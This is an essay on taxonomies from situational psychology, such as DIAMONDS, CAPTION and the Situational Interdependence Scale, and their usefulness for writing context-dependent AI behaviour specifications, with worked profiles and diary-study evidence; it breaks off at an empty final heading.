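# What taxonomies from situational psychology offer for specifying context-dependent AI behaviour

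## Situations, norms and behaviour specifications: the basic ideas

Situational psychology is the part of personality and social psychology that studies the circumstances people act in rather than the people themselves. Over the past decade or so, its researchers have built taxonomies that describe any situation by a handful of perceived qualities, such as how much work it demands or how threatening it feels, much as a personality questionnaire describes a person by a handful of traits. Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem when they publish documents about how their models should behave, because much of what counts as good behaviour depends on the situation in which someone is using the model.

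Three users might ask a model for a joke in the same words but need different responses. One asks two days after a parent's funeral, having spent the previous hour asking the model how to close a dead person's bank account. Another is a student using tutoring software, halfway through a practice exam paper. The third is a comedy writer, who types the request below a half-finished sketch about undertakers. The bereaved user probably wants something gentle, and a joke about coffins could hurt. The student can have a quick joke before returning to the practice paper. The writer needs half a dozen to choose from, and jokes about coffins suit the sketch. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same contrast: what suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a teaching assistant or a search engine.

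A written rule could cover these cases by listing them, with one line for the bereaved, one for students and one for comedy writers. But if a comedian asks for help with the funny parts of her father's eulogy, two of those lines apply and conflict. The rule could instead refer to the qualities that made the cases different, such as how much pain, work to be done and freedom to be playful each one involves. The eulogy involves a good deal of all three, so it is no longer an exception, though somebody still has to decide what the model should do with that combination.

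### Cues, characteristics and classes

The list of cases and the list of qualities use different kinds of information about a situation. *Principles of Situation Research* (Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder, 2015) named these kinds cues, characteristics and classes. Psychologists still use these names, for example in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026).

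A situation cue is an observable feature of a situation, such as who is there, which objects are around, what is happening, where it is happening or when. Suppose it is nine o'clock on a Tuesday in a conference room. Six colleagues sit round a table, and one is showing slides of the quarter's sales while the head of department takes notes. A camera and a clock could record all of these cues, and none of them has psychological meaning yet.

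A situation characteristic is a quality that somebody perceives in those cues. In the Tuesday meeting, there is work to do, the figures take some thought, and the presenter may be criticised. Someone using DIAMONDS, a taxonomy of eight such characteristics, would score the meeting on each of them, such as Duty and Sociality, and the list of scores is the meeting's situation profile. People at the same table may score it differently. Bauditz and colleagues remark that one person may find a conference room stressful while another finds it energising.

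A situation class is a group of similar situations with a common name, such as "work meetings". Researchers can group situations by shared cues or by similar profiles, and the resulting classes can differ a good deal. For example, the Tuesday meeting belongs with Friday's farewell party if situations are grouped by cues, because the same six people hold both in the same room, but its profile may be closer to that of an oral exam.

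Rauthmann and colleagues argue that a person's own feelings and behaviour are not part of that person's situation, because including them would make explanations circular. One would end up saying that a situation excited someone because he found it exciting. But one person's behaviour can be a cue for somebody else. In the case of the grieving user, the grief is a state of the user, while the messages about the funeral and the bank account are the cues the model has to work from.

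### Why psychologists wanted a taxonomy

In 1936 Kurt Lewin, one of the founders of social psychology, proposed that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment, or B = f(P, E). The formula does not specify the function, and psychologists argued for decades about which of the two inputs matters more. This person–situation debate broke out after Walter Mischel, in 1968, attacked the idea that personality traits predict behaviour well. Bauditz and colleagues recount that it pushed theorists towards models in which personality is itself partly a pattern of responses to situations. Settling the debate required measuring both inputs. Psychologists had the Big Five for persons, a widely shared set of broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, but nothing comparable for situations. An experimenter might leave a participant out of a computerised ball game and label the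 result "social exclusion", often without checking whether the participant saw it that way or whether it resembled any exclusion outside the laboratory. Rauthmann and colleagues report that when sixteen researchers met in Berlin in 2013 to discuss the state of the field, they realised that its findings were insular and that it had no agreed framework for studying situations. A taxonomy of situation characteristics was meant to supply the missing measure, so that researchers could describe a job interview and a family dinner on the same scales and test how closely differences between situations are related to differences in behaviour.

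### Two kinds of norm

Deciding what to do in a situation requires norms as well as a description of the situation. The word "norm" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Descriptive norms are what people usually do, and injunctive norms are what people think one ought to do. In the Tuesday meeting, four of the six colleagues may be looking at their phones while somebody is presenting, even though all six think they shouldn't.

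Leibo and colleagues draw a related distinction between conventions and norms. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. It counts as a norm only when people across a large group, including strangers, also habitually approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Their "norm" is therefore close to an injunctive norm.

A developer writing rules for a model will mostly want injunctive norms. If people commonly pass on gossip about a colleague's illness, that is a poor reason for a model to do so. The psychological evidence, however, covers both descriptive and injunctive norms. Diary studies record what people did. Other studies collect appropriateness ratings, in which people rate on a numerical scale how fitting a behaviour is in a given situation. These ratings come closer to what people think one ought to do. A taxonomy could predict behaviour well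 and appropriateness ratings badly, or the reverse.

Some norms are also hard to write down. Leibo and colleagues call a norm implicit when a community has no standard way of putting it into words. Their example is how close to stand to someone in conversation, where people can recognise a breach when they see it. Among friends and relatives, what is appropriate also depends on shared history, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. Situation characteristics might help with implicit norms, since people can rate how fitting a behaviour is without being able to state the rule behind it. It is harder to see how they would help with the dinner bill, since whose turn it is depends on who paid last time.

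### What a behaviour specification is

A behaviour specification is an AI developer's written statement of how its model should act. OpenAI has published successive versions of its specification, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes it as a written set of rules, values and behavioural expectations. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have.

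Both companies present these documents as targets and concede that their models sometimes miss them, but they write for different readers. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it writes primarily for people, including users, developers, policymakers and its own staff, who need to be able to understand and dispute the intended behaviour. Anthropic writes primarily for Claude. A vocabulary for situations would have to suit both people and models.

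Even if a model reads situations well without a taxonomy, people may still need shared words for stating which differences between situations ought to change its behaviour. Leibo and colleagues point out that models trained on human text already grasp much of what safety researchers once expected to have to spell out. A language model asked to do what a human janitor would do doesn't need to be told that a sweet wrapper on the floor is probably rubbish and a mobile phone on the floor probably belongs to someone. This might suggest that developers could simply write "behave appropriately". But OpenAI, addressing a closely related question, argues that where people disagree about the right behaviour, intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, and that a one-line rule leaves the public with nothing to debate. That seems right. OpenAI has also been writing more about context.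 Its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), adds a subsection on considering context carefully and a default on following relevant social norms.

### Four tests for a taxonomy

Psychologists built their taxonomies to describe people's lives, and a taxonomy can do that well without helping anyone write rules for a model. To be useful for writing rules, it must pass four tests, here called coverage, recognition, separation and shared meaning.

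Coverage is the requirement that the taxonomy can describe the situations that actually arise, including the odd ones. Leibo and colleagues and OpenAI both write of a "long tail", the very many contexts that are each rare but together make up a large part of use. The Model Spec has grown partly by patching. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a living document that changes as the company finds new cases to specify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning from the latest version that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases that nobody fully anticipated. Dimensions help with coverage because any situation can receive a score for Duty, whereas a list of classes has a gap wherever somebody forgot a class. But gaps in a set of dimensions are harder to spot, because a situation still gets a complete and plausible-looking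 profile when none of the dimensions measures what matters about it. Coverage also depends on whose situations the researchers started from. A scheme drawn from people's daily lives may fit a conversation with a chatbot fairly well but be a poorer fit for an AI agent that reorganises a company's files overnight.

The model must also be able to score the dimensions from what it can observe, or it cannot use the profile. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what is visible in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full circumstances or what will happen to its answer afterwards. Rauthmann and colleagues distinguish people who rate a situation from inside it, bystanders who witness it, and outsiders who rate it from a written description, photographs or a video. A chatbot is usually in something like the position of an outsider with a written description. Bauditz and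 colleagues point out, in connection with diary research, that such a description contains only what the person in the situation thought worth reporting. If the bereaved user opens a new conversation and types only the request for a joke, the model has no cue to the funeral, whichever taxonomy it uses.

Separation requires that situations calling for different behaviour have different profiles. Suppose p(s) is the profile of a situation s, and b(s) is the right behaviour in it. A rule that refers only to profiles is a function g from profiles to behaviours, and it gets every situation right only if b(s) = g(p(s)) for all s. If even one pair of situations shares a profile but calls for different behaviour, no such function exists, however carefully the rule is worded. Situations with different profiles can still call for the same behaviour. The requirement is stricter in practice because scores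 contain error, so two profiles must differ by more than that error before a model can act on the difference.

Some pairs of situations might share a profile of perceived qualities but call for different behaviour. A student working through last year's exam paper at home and a student sitting this year's paper for a grade are both under an obligation, thinking hard and perhaps anxious. Showing how to solve question seven is tutoring in the first case and helping someone cheat in the second. The difference is a rule of the institution, and it is an open question whether any perceived quality captures it. Roles raise the same worry. *Situation Change* (Rauthmann and Sherman, 2016) describes someone who comes home from the gym and is a spouse in the hallway, a parent in the children's room and a worker in the home office, with different rules of behaviour for each role. If profiles miss such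 differences, a specification would also have to name the role or institution, and so fall back on cues.

The last test, shared meaning, is that a dimension must mean the same thing to different people and in different cultures. People don't have to agree about particular situations. Rauthmann and colleagues imagine two people whose tasks are piling up. Susan, who is very conscientious, sees a situation that calls for urgent action, and Dana, who tends to procrastinate, does not. They score the situation differently, but their scores are comparable if they have the same idea of what it means for something to need doing. A specification would then only have to settle whether the model should go by how most people would see the situation or by how this user sees it. There is a bigger problem if "duty" means tasks and deadlines to one group of people and obligations to one's parents to another.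 Equal scores then stand for different things, and a rule for situations high in Duty means something different for each group. Psychologists say a scale has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in different groups, so that one can compare their scores.

Cultures can understand the dimensions in the same way and still have different norms. Mourners in two countries could agree on how sad and how sociable a wake is, but disagree about whether to tell jokes at it. A developer could deal with that by keeping the dimensions and writing different rules for different places. This wouldn't work if the dimensions themselves meant different things in different cultures, because the local rules would have no common description to start from.

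These tests conflict with one another. Adding dimensions should improve coverage and separation, since a longer profile is more likely to capture whatever distinguishes the practice paper from the graded one. But the model also has to infer each added dimension from a few lines of text, and the word for that dimension may not translate well.

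## How the taxonomies were built and what they contain

Psychologists built DIAMONDS and most competing taxonomies with a procedure they already used to study personality. Researchers ask many people to describe situations from their own lives and rate each one on a long list of statements. They then group the statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and name each group as a dimension. Most doubts about the taxonomies concern which statements were on the list or how the researchers decided how many dimensions to keep.

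### From ratings to dimensions

Suppose several hundred people each describe what they were doing at seven o'clock yesterday evening. They then rate the situation on statements such as "a job needs to be done", "other people are counting on me to finish something" and "the situation is humorous". Ratings on the first two will tend to go together, whether the job was a tax return or a blocked sink, and neither will tell you much about the third. With three statements anyone can see the pattern. With 89 there are 3,916 pairs to compare, so researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many variables by a few underlying ones. Its basic equation is

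x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λₘfₘ + e

Here x is the rating that a situation receives on one statement, and f₁ to fₘ are the situation's scores on m unobserved factors. The λs are the statement's loadings, which measure how strongly it depends on each factor, and e is the part of the rating that the factors don't explain. If the factors don't correlate with one another and everything is in standard units, you can predict the correlation between any two statements from their loadings alone, by multiplying the two loadings on each factor and adding up the products. Two statements that load 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and zero on the rest should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all 3,916 correlations at once.

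Researchers have to choose the number of factors themselves, because adding a factor never makes the fit worse. They stop when another one adds little or makes no sense, and two competent teams may stop at different numbers. Researchers also name each factor by reading the statements with the highest loadings on it and deciding what they have in common, such as duty.

Researchers without a firm theory use exploratory factor analysis, which lets every statement load on every factor. Those with a theory can use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify beforehand which statements belong to which factor and test how well that structure fits the data.

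### The Riverside Situational Q-sort and DIAMONDS

The list behind DIAMONDS is the Riverside Situational Q-sort (RSQ), which has had between 81 and 90 statements, depending on the version. In a Q-sort, the rater sorts statements into piles, from least to most characteristic of the situation, usually with a limit on how many can go in each pile. *Psychological situations illuminate the meaning of human behavior* (Halevy, Kreps and De Dreu, 2019) recounts that the RSQ's makers modelled it on a personality measure, the California Adult Q-Sort, and assumed that people think about situations much as they think about persons. Researchers have since used it widely. *The world at 7* had 5,447 members of college communities in 20 countries use it, in 14 languages, to describe their previous evening.

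Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues, in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS* (2014), reduced an 89-statement version to eight dimensions, using samples from several countries. The dimensions are:

- Duty, which is high when something needs to be done, such as a task, an obligation or a problem. Filling in a tax return on the last possible day is high in Duty.
- Intellect, which is high when a situation stimulates or demands deep thought, as a chess match does.
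- Adversity, which is high when someone faces an open threat, for example from a rival, a critic or a bully. One RSQ statement of this kind is about "being dominated or bossed around".
- Mating, which is high when a situation has romantic or sexual possibilities. A first date is the obvious example.
- pOsitivity, which is high when a situation is pleasant and playful, and also simple and clear, like a picnic with old friends. (The odd capital is there to spell the acronym.)
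- Negativity, which is high when a situation may bring on frustration, anxiety, guilt or anger. Waiting for biopsy results is high in Negativity, though nobody is threatening the patient and Adversity may be low.
- Deception, which is high when people may be lying, disloyal or out to sabotage something. Buying a used car from a seller who has "lost" the service records would count.
- Sociality, which is high when people can talk, get on and become closer, as at dinner with a new neighbour.

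The characteristics in some of these bundles are less closely related than the bundles' names suggest. The pOsitivity dimension, for example, covers both fun and simplicity, so a fun but difficult crossword and a dull but easy errand could both score in the middle. An AI model with only the score could not distinguish a user who was enjoying a challenge from one who was merely untroubled.

Rauthmann and colleagues report that different raters "substantially agreed" on the eight dimensions, and that the dimensions were tied to situation cues. Agreement matters because one person's rating mixes facts about the situation with facts about the person. *The Situation of Situation Research* (2020), a review by Rauthmann and Sherman, explains how to separate the two. If everybody rates the same set of situations, the variation in ratings splits up as follows:

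rating = overall average + perceiver + situation + (perceiver × situation) + error

Some people find most situations stressful, which is a perceiver effect. Nearly everyone finds a job interview more stressful than a picnic, which is a situation effect. Somebody may still find picnics more stressful than interviews, which is an interaction between perceiver and situation. A model told to go by how most people would see a situation needs the situation effect, while one told to go by how a particular user sees it also needs the other two. Many studies can't separate these effects. According to the review, researchers commonly ask participants to rate only their own situation and then treat the answer as a fact about the situation, and only a handful of studies had done better by 2020.

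Sorting 89 statements is also slow, so the taxonomists wrote shorter scales. The first, the RSQ-8, has 32 statements. *Measuring the Situational Eight DIAMONDS Characteristics of Situations* presents its successor, the S8*, which has 24 statements with loadings between 0.57 and 0.92. Squaring a loading gives the proportion of a statement's variation shared with its dimension, which is about a third for the weakest statement and about 85 per cent for the strongest. Shortening the scale seems to have lost little, since the two scales show nearly identical correlations with cues from written descriptions of the situations.

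### A worked profile

The colleague presenting at the Tuesday sales meeting might half suspect that someone in the room would enjoy seeing her numbers proved wrong. The table shows an illustrative profile of the meeting as she sees it, alongside profiles of an oral exam and Friday's farewell party, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

| Dimension | Sales meeting | Oral exam | Farewell party |
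|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Intellect | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Adversity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mating | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pOsitivity | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Negativity | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Deception | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sociality | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A simple way to compare two profiles is to square the difference on each dimension and add up the results. This gives 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11 for the meeting and the exam, and 73 for the meeting and the party. The meeting is much closer to the exam, though it shares its room and all of its people with the party.

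The sum gives one point of Deception the same weight as one point of Sociality. That may do for describing someone's week, but a developer would probably want different weights, because a hint that somebody is cheating the user should change a model's answer more than a slightly warmer conversation does. Factor analysis can't supply those weights, since the loadings only measure which statements go together.

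### The rivals and where they start

CAPTION was built from adjectives, on the premise that the language people use about situations reflects the features that matter in them. According to Halevy and colleagues, Parrigon and colleagues (2017) found thousands of candidate adjectives in millions of words of text, then shortened the list using ratings from experts and lay people, followed by statistical methods. *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* (2024) notes that the text came from the subtitles of American films made between 1900 and 2007. Film characters presumably encounter more malice and humour than most people do, though the later ratings should have corrected for some of that.

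The seven CAPTION dimensions are Complexity ("analytical", "scholarly"), Adversity ("exhausting", "stressful"), Positive Valence ("loving", "affectionate"), Typicality ("regular", "normal"), Importance ("effective", "beneficial"), humOr ("silly", "funny") and Negative Valence ("malicious", "repulsive"). Two of these labels can mislead readers who know DIAMONDS. Adversity in CAPTION means that a situation is draining, whereas in DIAMONDS it means that someone is under threat, so moving house is high in the first but not necessarily in the second. A rule about "situations high in adversity" would therefore need to specify which taxonomy it uses. Positive Valence in CAPTION is mostly about warmth between people, so a solitary afternoon with a good novel might score low on it.

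The Situational Affordances for Adaptive Problems (SAAP) scale measures how far a situation helps or hinders goals related to self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, care of kin, finding a mate, keeping a mate and status. Brown, Neel and Sherman (2015), in *Measuring the Evolutionarily Important Goals of Situations*, draw on a theory that such goals evolved because they helped people to reproduce. In *Development of a scale for the measurement of evolutionarily important situation characteristics* (2014), participants recalled a situation from the previous day and rated it on 64 statements about these seven problems. Exploratory and confirmatory factor analyses then reduced the list to 28 statements.

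The Situational Interdependence Scale (SIS) is based on a theory of how people's actions affect one another's results. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *How do people think about interdependence?*, trace the theory to Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, who in 1978 analysed the smallest possible case, in which two people have two options each and there are four possible outcomes. They worked out how much each person's result depended on their own choice, their partner's choice and the combination of the two. This analysis yielded four dimensions, and later work added two more. According to the theory, these six dimensions describe how social situations actually differ. Gerpott and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary people also see situations that way.

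They wrote 242 statements and used ratings from ten scholars who knew the theory to cut these to 72, twelve for each of six dimensions. In four online studies with about 300 Americans each, participants described a recent situation with at least one other person in about ten sentences, then rated it. Some people might recall only the more memorable kinds of situation, so in the last two studies the researchers gave participants a random time on the previous day and asked about an interaction near it. The final scale leaves out coordination and has 30 statements covering the other five dimensions: mutual dependence, power, conflict, future interdependence and information certainty.

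Power here means the degree to which one person determines both people's outcomes while the other has no influence on that person's. Conflict means the degree to which the behaviour that is best for one is worst for the other. Neither matches any DIAMONDS dimension. Two people haggling politely over a second-hand sofa have largely opposed interests, but there is no threat and there may be no lying. The closest DIAMONDS comes to power is its statement about being bossed around, which covers only the person being bossed. A situation in which one person could sack the other but is being nice to them need not score high on any of the eight dimensions. Gerpott and colleagues found that the SIS explained 24 per cent of the variance in cooperation beyond what DIAMONDS explained, which suggests that the two differ in more than wording.

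The remaining three are less well known. Situation Five starts from German adjectives and has five dimensions. Situation Six comes from *The situation six* (Oreg, Edwards and Rauthmann, 2020), which combined a study of Hebrew adjectives with experience sampling, in which participants report on their situation as they go about their day. Its dimensions are Negativity, Positivity, Familiarity, Demandingness, Oddness and Straightforwardness. *An Exploration of Subjective Situation Dimensions Associated With Situation-Specific Behavior* used both laboratory situations and ones that participants listed freely, and found five dimensions close to the Big Five personality traits. One is dominance and aggression, and another is situation strength, roughly how clearly a situation determines what people should do.

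### Which dimensions recur

The next table aligns the dimensions of five of the taxonomies. It matches them by definition, or by name for Situation Six, so some matches are loose.

| What the dimension is about | DIAMONDS | CAPTION | Situation Six | SAAP | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat from others | Adversity, Deception | Negative Valence | – | Self-protection | – |
| Stress and bad feeling | Negativity | Adversity | Negativity | – | – |
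| Tasks and goals | Duty | Importance (partly) | Demandingness | – | – |
| Hard thinking | Intellect | Complexity | Straightforwardness (reversed) | – | – |
| Enjoyment | pOsitivity | humOr | Positivity | – | – |
| Routine or novelty | – | Typicality | Familiarity, Oddness | – | – |
| Company and closeness | Sociality | Positive Valence | – | Affiliation | Mutual dependence (partly) |
| Romance | Mating | – | – | Finding and keeping a mate | – |
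| Power | – | – | – | Status (partly) | Power |
| Conflict of interests | – | – | – | – | Conflict |
| Later dealings, and knowing what the other wants | – | – | – | – | Future interdependence, information certainty |
| Family and health | – | – | – | Care of kin, disease avoidance | – |

The upper rows of the table have more entries than the lower ones. The seven taxonomies have 43 dimensions between them, which *The Situation of Situation Research* groups into a tentative "Replicable Six": threat, stress, tasks, processing (mental effort), fun and mundaneness. The first five resemble the Big Five personality traits. The review suggests several reasons, including that people may understand a situation partly through the personalities of those present. The resemblance in DIAMONDS could also arise because its statements derive from a personality questionnaire, but this explanation fits the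 adjective studies less well.

DIAMONDS has no dimension for typicality, though one might be useful to people writing rules for AI behaviour. A rule that works in ordinary situations is more likely to fail when a request is unusual for its setting, and a typicality dimension would help identify those requests.

The more serious gaps in DIAMONDS are power and conflict of interests. Suppose a manager asks a model to help word a message asking an employee to give up a free Saturday, and an employee asks for help with a message asking the manager for a Saturday off. Both have something to get done, feel slightly awkward, and want to stay on good terms, so their DIAMONDS profiles could well be the same. But the employee may not feel free to refuse the manager, so a thoughtful assistant might suggest that the manager's message make refusal easy. DIAMONDS probably fails the separation test here,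 and the SIS passes it. However, the SIS has little to offer when someone is working alone, such as on a spreadsheet.

### Twenty thousand interactions, coded by machine

All of these taxonomies come from a word list or from a few hundred or a few thousand people who each described a situation or two. In *The Structure of Social Situations*, Bhatia, Yang and Cohen (2026) instead used generative AI to code more than 20,000 descriptions of interactions between two people, taken from participants' stories, published fiction, blogs and autobiographical narratives. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Uses AI to Examine Social Exchanges and Interactions*, the models coded four kinds of cues: the relationship between the two people, their activity, the location and their goals. They also coded the situation characteristics that earlier taxonomies had proposed.

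The "why" fits the notion of a cue less easily, because a camera can record that two people are in a kitchen but not that one of them is hoping for an apology. Most stories tell the reader such things, but chatbot users often leave them out.

Bhatia and colleagues derived a catalogue of dozens of situation classes from the coded features rather than from a theory, and the stories cover many situations that a theorist would be unlikely to list, such as mishaps with pets. They then placed each class on the dimensions of conflict, power and duty, which came from separate research traditions. A developer could look up a familiar class to find its usual characteristics, or search for classes with particular characteristics, such as high duty and high conflict. The study also found systematic associations between the characteristics of different taxonomies, and between characteristics and cues,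 in line with earlier and much smaller studies.

How far those associations can be trusted depends on the coder. If a language model reads that a character is talking to her boss, it may code the relationship as "boss" and the situation as high in power because the two ideas go together in its training text, whether or not this boss has any power over her. The cue and the characteristic would then correlate partly because the same kind of system coded both. Human raters have stereotypes too, but researchers can at least compare the ratings of people inside a situation with those of outside observers, which they can't do for characters in a novel. Bhatia and colleagues list the biases of current language models as a limitation, along with the restriction to English and the use of short stories, which probably leave out more complex and nuanced situations.

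For AI models, the method may matter as much as the catalogue. It shows that software can assign characteristics to written descriptions in bulk, which a specification based on profiles would require. However, these descriptions were detailed and had been written so that a reader could follow the events.

### Whether the number of dimensions is a discovery

DIAMONDS has eight dimensions, CAPTION and SAAP have seven, Situation Six has six and the other three taxonomies have five. If the number of dimensions were a fact about situations, we would expect these counts to agree better. Even the same list of items doesn't always produce the same number. *Situational taxonomy of major dimensions in Estonia* (Leesmaa) had 293 students at the University of Tartu use the RSQ, and found that six factors described their situations better than eight. One student project with one sample is weak evidence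 against DIAMONDS, but we would expect such a result if the choice of eight had been close.

A bigger worry is what the list includes, because factor analysis can only group statements that somebody wrote down. If the RSQ had included six statements about rain, umbrellas and wet shoes, their ratings would have correlated and a ninth dimension would have appeared. It would have reflected a real difference between situations, but nobody would call it one of the basic dimensions of social life. Similarly, a list with no statements about who controls whose results can't produce a power dimension, however important power is. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) saw the problem before any of the seven taxonomies existed. They pointed out that a catalogue of situations taken from social psychology would inherit that field's preoccupations. They preferred to ask lay people what changes the way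 their personality shows, though they granted that lay accounts may also be biased.

Both the data and the researchers' judgement shaped the dimensions of the SIS. Gerpott and colleagues wrote statements for six dimensions and expected to find all six, but they dropped coordination after testing. Statements describing high and low coordination should have correlated negatively, but they correlated positively, at 0.24 in one study and 0.34 in the next. The coordination statements also overlapped with those on mutual dependence, and even experts had trouble sorting them. Statements describing high and low power also correlated positively, at 0.30 and 0.38, but the researchers kept that dimension because experts could tell which statements were about power. They concluded that the wording was too hard and wrote new statements in a simpler format. A team less committed to the power dimension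 might have kept only four. Columbus and Molho's later review, *Subjective interdependence and prosocial behaviour*, uses only three dimensions to describe how people picture interdependence: mutual dependence, conflict of interests and relative power.

Rauthmann and colleagues have replied to this worry, in part by saying that the eight DIAMONDS dimensions do not exhaust the characteristics of situations. They offer DIAMONDS as a common language that brings together the dimensions researchers most often find, much as the Big Five does for personality. On this reading, a missing dimension does not refute the taxonomy, though it still leaves a gap for anyone who wants to write rules.

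Another argument for the taxonomies is that they converge. Soon after CAPTION came out, *The description of situations* (2018) pointed out that it overlapped empirically and theoretically with DIAMONDS, although CAPTION began with adjectives and DIAMONDS with a Q-sort. *The Situation of Situation Research* extends the argument to all seven taxonomies, which seem to keep finding six similar domains despite using different statements, samples and methods. If the initial lists of items alone determined the results, different lists should have produced different domains.

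This is a good argument for the content of the shared dimensions and a weaker one for their number. The review calls the six-part structure speculative because no study had given all seven scales to the same people. The teams also overlap: Rauthmann worked on both DIAMONDS and Situation Six, and Sherman on both DIAMONDS and SAAP. For Situation Six, Oreg and colleagues confirmed their six Hebrew dimensions with English adjectives among Americans, but Parrigon and colleagues started from English adjectives and arrived at seven. Both structures therefore seem to fit English adequately.

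A better defence is that the counts differ because the taxonomies work at different levels of detail. SAAP separates finding a mate from keeping one, while DIAMONDS has a single Mating dimension, and neither is wrong. *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies*, which merged the two scales in a South Korean sample, found seven domains that collapse into three broad ones: negativity, positivity and tasks. If situations do form a hierarchy like this, there is no single right number of dimensions, and a developer can choose the level of detail that the rules need. Three dimensions would be easier for a model to score and would probably replicate better across samples. But a funeral and a blackmail attempt are both very negative, not at all positive and full of things to do, so a model given only those three scores would have to treat them alike.

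## Diary studies: whether the dimensions predict what people do

A taxonomy can sort situations neatly without predicting what people do in them. Psychologists have mostly tested whether taxonomies predict behaviour by using diaries, in which people describe a situation they are in, or were in the day before, rate it, and report how they behaved. If situation characteristics matter, a person should behave more consistently across situations with similar profiles than across those with different ones.

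Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, tested this with 202 students. On four occasions over several weeks, each student wrote on an index card what they had been doing at a set time the day before. They then described the situation using an 81-statement version of the RSQ, the list that DIAMONDS later came from, and their own behaviour using a list of 67 statements, such as "tries to control the situation". Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, reprints the study with some of the cards, on which students describe taking a midterm, playing softball with a sister and making dinner for a boyfriend.

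The four situations make six pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured similarity by correlating a student's 81 ratings of one situation with the same student's 81 ratings of the other. They measured consistency in the same way, using the 67 behaviours. They then averaged the results across the six pairs to give each student one score for similarity and one for consistency. Across students, the two scores correlated at 0.66, which is very high for this kind of research. Individual students also tended to behave most consistently across their most similar pairs of situations. The average within-student correlation was 0.63, though it was negative for about 13 per cent of students.

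This is good evidence that perceived qualities of situations are associated with behaviour. It is weaker evidence for any particular taxonomy, because the researchers compared whole profiles of 81 statements and did not check whether eight dimensions would do as well.

### Which dimensions go with which behaviour

The original DIAMONDS paper linked single dimensions to reported behaviour. For example, competitive behaviour went with higher Deception and lower Sociality, according to Kesberg and Keller's *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* (2018). Sherman, Rauthmann and others then studied the eight dimensions in daily life in *The independent effects of personality and situations on real-time expressions of behavior and emotion* (2015), which Newswise described as one of the largest experience-sampling studies so far. Kesberg and Keller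 report that the dimensions predicted behaviour independently of personality, and that people who on average reported more Deception also behaved less honestly.

The finding about honesty compares different people's averages, so it may arise because dishonest people expect dishonesty everywhere or spend time with liars. It doesn't show whether the same person is less honest on days when others seem to be lying, which would be more useful to anyone writing rules for situations.

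The largest data set is in *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, by Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues. In it, 15,221 people, mostly students, in 61 countries and one further region each reported on one situation from the previous day. The researchers left out Deception because only one survey statement came close to it, and they grouped the reported behaviours into three kinds. The table shows the links they expected.

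| Behaviour | Example | More of it in situations high in | Less of it in situations high in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | "I dominated the situation" | Duty, Intellect | – |
| Enthusiasm | "I acted playful" | pOsitivity, Mating, Sociality | Negativity |
| Self-negativity | "I said negative things about myself" | Adversity, Negativity | pOsitivity |

The data broadly supported these predictions. The links between the dimensions and behaviour were sizeable and generalised well across countries, and personality traits did little to change them. People differ in how their behaviour shifts with, say, Sociality, but whether someone is an extravert predicts little about how theirs will shift.

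Some of these links are nearly true by definition. The statements about Agency include "I concentrated on or worked at a hard task", which comes close to the definition of Duty. Kuper and colleagues expected the two to correlate for this reason. The word "playful" also appears both in a statement about Enthusiasm and in the usual description of pOsitivity. The wording of the questionnaires therefore brings back some of the circularity that Rauthmann and colleagues wanted to avoid.

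### The situation and someone's reading of it

A diary rating depends on the rater as well as on the situation. Psychologists distinguish situation contact, which is what a person encounters, from situation construal, which is how the person interprets it. Researchers can isolate construal by asking many people about the same situation. Leiner, Scherndl and Ortner (2018), in *How Do Men and Women Perceive a High-Stakes Test Situation?*, surveyed 747 applicants to an Austrian medical school just after they had all sat the same four-hour entrance test. The men saw slightly more opportunity to socialise and to deceive than the women did.

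In a diary study everyone is in a different situation, so researchers need someone else to rate each situation too. Sherman and colleagues gave each index card to four research assistants, who rated the situation on the same 81 statements. The assistants knew nothing about the student's mood or temperament. Their average rating is therefore a rough estimate of how the situation would look to most people, and any difference between it and the student's own rating is due to construal, knowledge that didn't fit on the card, or error.

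The correlation between similarity and consistency fell from 0.66 to 0.33 when the researchers measured similarity from the assistants' ratings rather than the students'. In a model with both sets of ratings, the assistants' ratings added almost nothing, with a coefficient of 0.06. The students' behaviour seemed to follow their own view of the situation.

The assistants knew less about the situations than the students did. From one card they learned only that the student was watching television, so they couldn't tell whether the evening was pleasant or the student was avoiding a flatmate after an argument. But having more information doesn't seem to make observers' ratings as predictive as participants' own. Bauditz and colleagues describe an experience-sampling study in which observers who were present also rated the situation, and the participants' ratings were still the better predictor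 of how they said they were feeling and acting.

A chatbot working from a short description could probably get closer to 0.33 than to 0.66, although, unlike the research assistants, it can ask the user for more detail.

### Current estimates

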